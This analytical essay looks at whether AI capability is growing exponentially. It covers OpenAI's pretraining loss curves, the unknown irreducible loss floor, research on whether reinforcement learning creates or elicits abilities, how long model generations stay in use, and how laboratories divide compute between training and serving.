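The base models may have improved even though their loss was equal. Better training methods can produce a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss, and a cheaper model can reason for longer at the same price. The newer base models may also have improved at things that OpenAI's code doesn't test, such as understanding images or languages other than English. Still, the benchmark gains of those years were mostly in mathematics and programming, and a base model that was better at programming should have had a lower loss on code. Post-training and longer reasoning are therefore a more likely explanation for most of the gains than better base models.

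If underlying capability means the quality of the base model, then OpenAI's underlying capability barely grew for almost three years and then grew fast. But few people who used GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025 would say that OpenAI's models barely improved in that time. This counts against the definition, unless reinforcement learning only uncovered abilities that GPT-4's base model already had.

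### The unknown floor

No model will reach a log-perplexity of 0, because text contains choices that nobody could predict. A programmer may call a variable "n" or "count" for no particular reason. The loss from such choices is called the irreducible loss, or floor. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know how high the floor is, and the size of any improvement depends on it.

Better models can only remove the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.6, this removable loss fell by about half, from 0.31 for GPT-4 to 0.16 for the model at 0.76. If the floor is 0.3, it fell by only a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.46. The table also includes a floor of zero, which is impossible, for comparison, and shows how long the loss would take to reach each floor if it kept falling at METR's rate of 0.156 a year.

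| Floor | Removable loss, GPT-4 | Removable loss, model at 0.76 | Share removed | Years from 0.76 to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% | 1.0 |

With any floor in this range, the straight line of 2026 has to bend within a few years. As a curve approaches a floor, the removable loss may well shrink by a constant proportion each year. This is exponential decay, but it looks like a slowdown on a chart of raw log-perplexity. Because the floor is unknown, the loss alone can't show whether pretraining is improving at a steady, rising or falling proportional rate. The data give only an upper limit on the floor, which must lie below the lowest loss that any model has reached.

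Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while smaller gains in loss bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, since the last errors to disappear are presumably those that take the most understanding to avoid, such as errors in predicting the next line of a subtle algorithm. But his argument makes loss much weaker evidence of growth. If a steep curve means fast progress, and a flattening curve also means fast progress because the floor is near, then no curve could count against the claim that progress is fast unless someone had first estimated the floor independently.

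### Can the fall of 2026 be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but thinks it possible. He notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than for generalising to other kinds of text. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the scores and has little effect on the differences between them. But a small sample of one company's code may be a poor guide to how well a model predicts contracts, novels or chemistry papers. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining, and he concedes that it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

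The same concession applies, to a lesser extent, to recent models. If a developer adds more code to the training mix, loss on code will fall faster than loss on other text. Raschka gives the proportion of code as an example of the unglamorous decisions that may bring further gains. Some of the steep fall in 2026 could therefore come from specialisation. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same curve for general text, which Pachocki says would help in comparing the early models with modern ones.

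A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also make models' scores hard to compare. OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not be corrected for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, so that each carries slightly more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's 0.904 per new token would then equal about 0.86 per old token, and much of its improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 would not appear in the chart. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids the problem.

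An uncorrected change of this kind could make the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, which would weaken the finding that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly equal base models. It wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

Comparing laboratories is harder still. Developers use different test sets and training data, so Anthropic's 0.8 would not mean the same as OpenAI's. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had this problem on a small scale when they trained models on a different public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They decided they couldn't compare the models by loss on one fixed body of text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made their results noisier. Pachocki hopes laboratories will find a transferable measure once they agree to be open about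 their figures. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one company's models matters most at first, and tracking that doesn't require a common scale.

Anthropic's loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides a partial check. It also falls over time, so the general trend is not unique to OpenAI's codebase. Kaplan values loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to IT之家, he mainly objects to relying on loss alone, because large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly raise ability without changing it. Pachocki concedes this point in his own essay, writing that chain-of-thought reasoning brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without changing perplexity.

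The 2026 drop is probably real. It is large compared with everything since GPT-4, and OpenAI had reason to keep it private because competitors could use it to judge where the company stands. Its exact size and how far it extends beyond code are much less certain.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or elicit them?

Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as a way to *elicit* abilities, while Kaplan writes that it *teaches* models to solve science problems and write code. Raschka's summary is close to Pachocki's view: pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. If this account is complete, the gains from GPT-4o to o3 came from elicitation. Otherwise, they came partly from growth in capability of a kind that log-perplexity can't detect.

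Researchers have tried to settle this by giving a base model many attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of single attempts therefore has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The argument is that reinforcement learning did not have to create any ability that the base model shows when given many attempts.

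In a hypothetical set of ten problems, the base model solves each one 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves six of them 95 per cent of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt is therefore 57 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the base model. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves practically all ten, while the trained model still solves only six. In this example, training makes the model far more useful but narrows the range of problems it can ever solve.

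In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern by comparing open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written-out solutions, did extend what the weaker model could do.

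A stranger result supports the same conclusion. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematical model from the Qwen family with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the 21-point gain must have come from habits the model already had. However, random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, so the result is more a warning about experiments on Qwen models than a general rule.

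Counting only final answers may overstate the base models' ability. Answers in the American competition AIME, often used as a test in this work, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues inspected some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the base models' rare successes. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting an attempt as a success only if another model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. Their result depends on how accurate the judging model was.

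The early experiments may also have trained too briefly. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it had been strong, the range of solvable problems narrowed, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so the experiment tests what reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model more directly than what it adds to a base model.

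These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised success over 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. This is to be expected, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model sometimes finds. It gets no signal from problems the model never solves and adds little on easy ones. Learning to solve problems of intermediate difficulty can bring harder ones within reach, and training can then continue on those.

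The distinction between creating and eliciting a capability also becomes a matter of degree on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000. If training raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it will finish more than one attempt in three. Training may only have made the model more consistent at steps it already knew, but nobody could in practice have got the finished task out of the old model, particularly without a reliable way to pick out the one good attempt. This is a large gain in capability if the number of attempts is fixed. It doesn't count as a gain if attempts are unlimited, but that standard would credit almost any model with almost any ability, since a base model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability.

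All of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and much less reinforcement learning. The figures for o1 and o3 come from commercial-scale models but can't separate the two explanations, because scores would rise at the same loss under either one. To separate them, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4o's base model many thousands of attempts at the problems o3 solves and check the reasoning as well as the answers. If the base model never found a valid solution to a large share of those problems, it would be hard to argue that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has.

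## Whether longer use of a model generation shows slower growth

One argument against exponential growth needs no loss curve or benchmark. It starts from how long people keep using each generation of models:

1. New generations of general-purpose models used to replace old ones quickly.
2. A generation now stays in use much longer.
3. If underlying capability were growing exponentially, users and developers would replace their models sooner.
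4. Therefore underlying capability is not growing exponentially.

People who pay for a model have good reason to notice when a better one comes out, and their choices are harder to manipulate than a test score. An early version of the argument that longer use of a model generation shows slower growth circulated online in early 2025. OpenAI had moved quickly from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, but almost two years had then passed without a GPT-5.

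The conclusion follows if premises 2 and 3 are both true. Premise 2 is hard to judge because "in use" can mean that a model is the best available, that its developer still offers it, that people still choose it, or that its base model still underlies new releases. These four lifetimes have not lengthened or shortened together, and it is easy to draw a conclusion about one from evidence about another.

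### The gaps between numbered models

The early version relied on a fifth quantity, the wait between models with successive numbers.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 |

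Critics of the argument pointed out at the time that the waits between GPT generations had been roughly doubling even when everyone thought progress was fast. If the doubling had continued, GPT-5 would have arrived in autumn 2028 and GPT-6 about 11 years later. Proponents reasonably replied that spending on AI had risen steeply in the meantime, so even an unchanged pace would have meant less progress per dollar.

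The waits between generations then got shorter. GPT-5 took less time than GPT-4 had, and GPT-6 Astra took less than half as long as GPT-5. Version numbers don't mark equal steps in capability, so these shorter waits are weak evidence of a speed-up, just as the gaps in early 2025 were weak evidence of a slowdown.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each numbered model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A hundredfold increase over the 469-day wait for GPT-3 means multiplying compute by about 36 a year, while the same increase over the 1,020-day wait for GPT-4 means multiplying it by about 5 a year. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer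 that even a fivefold yearly increase is ambitious and a tenfold one unrealistic. OpenAI could presumably keep up the earlier pace, and so release models sooner, only because its first training runs were small. The lengthening waits up to GPT-4 may therefore reflect limits on how fast a company can add computing power, and they are weak evidence of how much the models improved each year.

From GPT-4 onwards, the names are an even poorer guide. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, built from a few base models, and that the company keeps secret which came from which. Some releases with modest names brought a new base model, and some famous ones did not. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presents GPT-5 as a "unified system" that switches between quick answers and longer reasoning, so it wasn't a single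 model in the old sense either. One could also count o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released on 12 September 2024, as the real successor to GPT-4. The wait after GPT-4 would then be only 548 days, about half the wait before GPT-4.

A better approach is to measure how much the models improved in each interval. Epoch AI found that the 50 per cent time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase was smaller but took less time, so the growth rate hardly changed. On average, the horizon doubled every 197 days in the first interval and every 189 days in the second. These figures are rough because saturation leaves few tests that cover all three models, but they don't show the slowdown that many people inferred from the long wait.

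### Time as the best model

If "in use" means being the best model available, the opposite of premise 2 is true. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by mid-2026, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model had held it for about seven weeks.

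OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after only 75 days. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the older Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The new Astra scored 62 on that index, ahead of Carbon at 60 but behind Fable 5.2 at 65.

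How long a model stays at the top depends on how far ahead of its rivals it starts as well as how fast they improve, so short leads alone don't prove fast growth. Epoch AI found an acceleration in April 2024, equivalent to a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year on the current index. If rivals improve at the same pace as the frontier, a year-long lead at the earlier rate needs a head start of 8 points, while a seven-week lead at the later rate needs only 2. On this rough calculation, faster progress explains a factor of nearly two in the roughly sevenfold shortening of leads, and smaller head starts explain the remaining factor of four.

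Closer competition should produce smaller head starts. Suppose five equally good companies each release a model every 35 weeks, at evenly spaced times. The lead will then change every seven weeks, whether each new model is a great improvement or a trivial one. The Decoder notes that the chart can be read as showing how exceptional GPT-4 was or how much fiercer competition has become.

Some of the 17 changes may also be measurement errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended o1's lead in March 2025 by scoring 144.6 to o1's 142.7, but Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals for the two scores overlap (142.6 to 147.3 and 140.9 to 143.7), so o1 might have led for longer. This problem is likely to be common because the typical step is about 2 points.

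Long leads are easier to interpret than short ones. As long as the same model leads on a measure, the best released performance on that measure does not improve. GPT-4's year in the lead is therefore direct evidence that the best performance did not improve between March 2023 and February 2024, at least among released models.

### How long developers keep offering a model

Individuals use OpenAI's models in products such as ChatGPT, while other companies' software uses them through an interface called the API, which usually keeps old models for much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired and soon-to-be-retired models, and a November 2026 version of it give the dates on which models leave the API. Each lifetime in the table runs from the model's first release to the shutdown of its last general-purpose text version.

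| Model | Release | Leaves the API | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 4 January 2024 | 43 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 32 months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4½ months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |

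GPT-3 and GPT-4 each lasted three and a half years, while GPT-5 will have been available for little more than a third of that time. GPT-4's longevity sounds like what premise 2 describes, but nobody took GPT-3's equal longevity as a sign of stagnation.

The newest models make lifetimes look shorter than they are, because a model released in late 2025 can appear in the table only if OpenAI is retiring it early. GPT-5.2, released soon after GPT-5.1, isn't there because it had no shutdown date. Comparing the numbered flagships avoids most of this problem, since each is included no matter when OpenAI retires it. Their lifetimes were 43, 43 and 16 months, so they did not get longer.

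Models leave ChatGPT on a different schedule. GPT-4o was removed on 13 February 2026, after 21 months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*, OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.5's removal for 27 June 2026 and o3's for 26 August, giving each about 16 months. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was due to leave on 14 October, after about six months. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers could still use it through the API. As of mid-November, OpenAI had announced no date for removing it there. Whether GPT-5.5 counts as retired therefore depends on whether one means ChatGPT or the API.

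GPT-4.5 is an exception. OpenAI announced its removal from the API about six weeks after releasing it and recommended GPT-4.1 instead, but kept it in ChatGPT for almost a year after it left the API. Rapid progress in base models does not explain the early removal, because GPT-4.5 had the best base model OpenAI had released. Commercial reasons, which the next section discusses, are a more likely explanation.

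### What people actually use

A model that remains available may account for very little use. GPT-4o powered ChatGPT from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*. Half a year after GPT-5 replaced it, GPT-4o accounted for 0.1 per cent of daily use, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). That could still be many people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users.

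This collapse doesn't prove that users judged GPT-5 to be much better. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default, and people had to pick GPT-4o from a menu. Most people accept a default, so shares of use within ChatGPT reflect OpenAI's decisions at least as much as users' decisions.

Developers who buy models through an intermediary choose more freely. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the technology investor Tunguz (2026) examined the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. He found that from November 2025 to May 2026, models scoring more than 10 per cent below the best in this group handled about 84 per cent of the text the group processed. In one week of August 2026, six models handled 80 per cent of the volume. Their average score was about 77 per cent of the frontier's, and their average price was $0.50 per million tokens, compared with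 $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

These figures measure how far behind the frontier people buy, not how old their models are, so they give less support to premise 2 than they might seem to. Many cheap models are new. In the last week of May 2026, for example, the best model whose weights anyone could download, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 80 per cent as high as the frontier. Customers who switch to a newer cheap model every few months will never appear among the buyers of the best models.

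The share of use near the frontier also changed little as the frontier moved, from 17.5 per cent in the first 13 weeks of the sample to 14.6 per cent in the last 13. Meanwhile, the best score on Artificial Analysis's index rose by two-thirds between November 2025 and August 2026. Adoption of the best models can therefore be slow even when progress, as measured by that index, is fast.

Tunguz acknowledges that OpenRouter isn't representative. Its data exclude everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell directly, which probably includes much of the use of their most expensive models. He adds data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, which show a similar preference for cheaper models among Anthropic's own customers. A month after its launch, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6 per cent of the Anthropic tokens they used and 11 per cent of their spending. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,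 the most expensive of its main models at the time, had a larger share, at about a quarter of OpenAI tokens.

### Would exponential growth make people switch sooner?

For many tasks, a growing gap between the old model and the new one doesn't give people a growing reason to switch, although premise 3 assumes it does. In a hypothetical case, every new release doubles the odds of success on every task, so ability, measured in odds, grows exponentially. Two customers will each switch only if their success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points, because changing models takes time.

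The customer with an easy task starts with a success rate of 90 per cent. The next two releases would raise it to 94.7 and then 97.3 per cent, and the customer switches at the second. Less than 3 points then remain to be gained, so no future model can justify another switch. The customer with a hard task starts at 1 per cent. The first two releases would raise this to only 2 and then 4 per cent, so the customer waits for the third, which raises it to 7.5 per cent. The next two raise it to 14 and then 24 per cent, and the customer switches to both.

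Both customers see the same exponential improvement, but one has stopped replacing models and the other has just started. The average rate of replacement therefore depends on which tasks people do. Improvement in models can even lower that rate, because more tasks become easy for the models people already have.

A lot of everyday use does seem to involve easy tasks. In a poll of American adults for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58 per cent of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to look something up, and only 18 per cent had used it for technical tasks. Only a small fraction of users regularly turned on the models' reasoning modes. Epoch AI asks how much frontier progress matters to such users, since the leading benchmarks test things like programming and advanced mathematics. It suggests they may benefit anyway, because models that do well on those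 benchmarks also tend to be better at finding information. But a small improvement in simple lookups, such as finding opening hours, won't make many people change their habits.

Other reasons for keeping an old model have even less to do with its ability. A company that has built a model into its software has to check that everything still works with the new one. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost, and it normally gives them at least six months to do so. At seven weeks per leader, the top model on Epoch AI's index would change three or four times in those six months. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026, and in August it was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By mid-November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Sol had just come out. A customer who took the full six months to switch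 did so because testing takes time, while the models kept improving.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model on their own data have an especially strong reason to keep using it for as long as possible. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, and from 6 January 2027 its self-service fine-tuning platform will accept no new jobs, so these customers won't be able to repeat the training there on a newer model.

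Some people just like the old model, as the petition to bring back GPT-4o showed. One critic quoted by VentureBeat thought the campaign was a sign of trouble, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. Either way, their loyalty isn't evidence of how quickly newer models were improving at mathematics or code.

Frequent releases aren't evidence of fast growth either. Tunguz counts about 20 new models a month from the major laboratories, a rate that stayed flat from November 2025 to August 2026. Most of them didn't advance the frontier. The best score on Artificial Analysis's index jumped by 3 points or more about every three and a half months, with smaller steps in between. A company can also replace a model mainly to offer a cheaper one. Mynavi News reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of the two-month-old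 GPT-6 Astra on that index at $1.01 a task instead of $6.24.

Even when a release does add ability, use can change out of proportion to the gain, as it did when the models of November 2025 crossed Willison's invisible line in coding. Someone who tracked only which models people used could have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled before such a threshold and exploded after it.

### Where the argument holds

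Something close to premise 2 was true only of base models, because OpenAI's log-perplexity had a long plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI did train new base models in those years, and AI Futures Project lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as separate ones. But it built one product after another on base models of similar quality.

Most of the objections to premise 3 don't apply here. The public never sees a base model, so OpenAI didn't need to keep one for users who liked it or had built it into their software. Cost may still explain why OpenAI kept the old base, since it gave up GPT-4.5, which had a better one. But the loss figures show the stagnation directly, so nobody has to infer it from length of use. They support the narrow conclusion that the quality of the base models OpenAI released did not grow exponentially from early 2023 to late 2025. They support the broader conclusion about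 underlying capability only if we also assume that reinforcement learning adds none.

Even the narrow version is now out of date. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3, which fits the break that METR found in February 2026. The recovery was uneven at first, since he puts GPT-5.5 at about the same level as GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older. He calls the overall improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap and describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

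GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's index supports the narrow conclusion that the best score among released models did not rise from March 2023 to February 2024. It is weak evidence about the longer trend, because GPT-4 started so far ahead that rivals needed time to catch up. A large jump followed by a year without improvement can average out to the same rate of growth as a series of small steps.

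A year without a new leading model would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown now than in 2023, when OpenAI had a long head start. In 2026 OpenAI was exchanging the lead with Anthropic and Google every few weeks. If no laboratory released a better model for a year, at any price and with spending still rising, lack of competition would be a poor explanation. The main alternative to a real slowdown would be that the laboratories were withholding better models.

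## Why laboratories may put products before the next generation

A laboratory can go a long time without releasing a much better model for several reasons. It may have tried a larger pretraining run and gained little from it. It may have found that the same chips currently bring bigger gains elsewhere, such as in post-training. Or it may already have a better model that it isn't selling. Only the first of these explanations would suggest that underlying capability is nearing a limit.

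Serving customers, improving current models, running experiments and pretraining a larger model all compete for the same chips. They also compete for some of the same people, since an engineer who builds reinforcement-learning tasks for this year's product isn't preparing next year's pretraining run.

### How laboratories divide their chips

The best public figures come from leaked OpenAI financial documents and the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its planned stock-market listing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of the leaks that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and $1.8 billion on serving customers. The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter's spending is projected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly even. The Anthropic figures, from Tom's Hardware's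 *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, don't add up to 100 per cent because they leave out free access to Claude.

| Company and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 66% |

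OpenAI shifted chips towards customers while Anthropic shifted them towards research, so not every laboratory has put products first. Anthropic says its customers wanted more compute than it had, and each dollar it spent on serving them brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. It could presumably have earned more in the short term by moving chips from research to customers, and it would have had a strong reason to do so if it expected little from better models.

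However, a large research budget doesn't imply a large pretraining run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took only 9.6 per cent of its research and training spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, says a laboratory wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long and costly run.

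### What a larger model costs to serve

When a model processes a token, each of its parameters (weights) is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Serving a model therefore takes about 2 × parameters × tokens served arithmetic operations. Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens, because it also involves working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction.

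Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, learns from 10 trillion tokens and then serves 100 trillion:

training = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

serving = 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

Serving this model takes more than three times as much computation as training it did. For a model of any size, serving takes as much computation as training once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. OpenAI's accounts for 2024 look similar, with $1.8 billion spent on serving models and about $500 million on final training runs.

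With ten times the parameters and the same training text, the model would need ten times as much computation per token served. Training would take an extra 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations and serving an extra 1.8 × 10²⁶, so most of the added computation would come after release. But a developer who follows the standard scaling recipe also gives a larger model more text. With ten times as much text, training would take 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and serving would exceed that only after 300 trillion tokens. Serving a larger model therefore takes more computation than training it if the model is popular enough.

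This gives companies with many users a reason to train small models for longer. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters could match the original if it were trained on 40 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. Training would take twice as much computation, but serving each token would take half as much. Over 100 trillion served tokens, the total for training and serving would fall from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the saving would grow with every further token served.

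Actual costs differ from these counts. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. Generating text also tends to use less of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. Reasoning models widen the cost gap between large and small models because they write many more tokens per question.

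A company can avoid much of this cost by training a large model, using it to teach a smaller one, and selling only the smaller one. The cost of serving is therefore a better explanation for not selling a large model than for not training one.

### The case of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, known inside OpenAI as Orion, was the company's attempt at a much larger pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, those ranges imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to spread the run over several.

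According to employees cited in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the rest of the run added less than OpenAI had expected. The finished model, GPT-4.5, was also expensive. Lockwood lists it at $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and would have seen that as "a big disaster". High prices and weak coding are enough to explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API so soon.

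Poor sales don't show that pretraining had stopped working. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, a period too short for methods to have changed much. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its scores were at least as high as this trend predicted. This is good evidence that the gains from pretraining hadn't suddenly stopped, but slightly weaker evidence that they were as large as they should have been. OpenAI had nearly two years to improve its methods between the two models, so GPT-4.5 should have clearly beaten a trend based on compute alone.

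Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much better use of money than pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For example, if a developer had budgeted $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold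 without losing performance.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks to do this well at that scale. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt each task many times, and every token of every attempt takes more compute on a larger model. Time was short because rivals were taking OpenAI's customers and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI is less sure that OpenAI wanted a smaller model to reduce the cost of serving, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one. But distillation would not have helped with the deadline, because the large model has to be finished first.

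If Epoch AI is right, training compute fell because returns were better elsewhere, not because returns on pretraining were low. The argument relies on outsiders' estimates, but it fits the loss curves and benchmark scores, since GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o and still scored lower than reasoning models built on weaker bases. The best evidence for low returns is xAI's Grok 4. According to Transformer, it had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University blames weaker algorithms and says xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result". If he is right, Grok 4 is a poor test of what a larger run could achieve with better algorithms.

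### Signs of larger pretraining runs in 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep producing gains for so little compute. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, it would match pretraining after eight months. Tripling it would then take about as much compute as tripling pretraining, so it would no longer be a way to improve models with relatively little compute.

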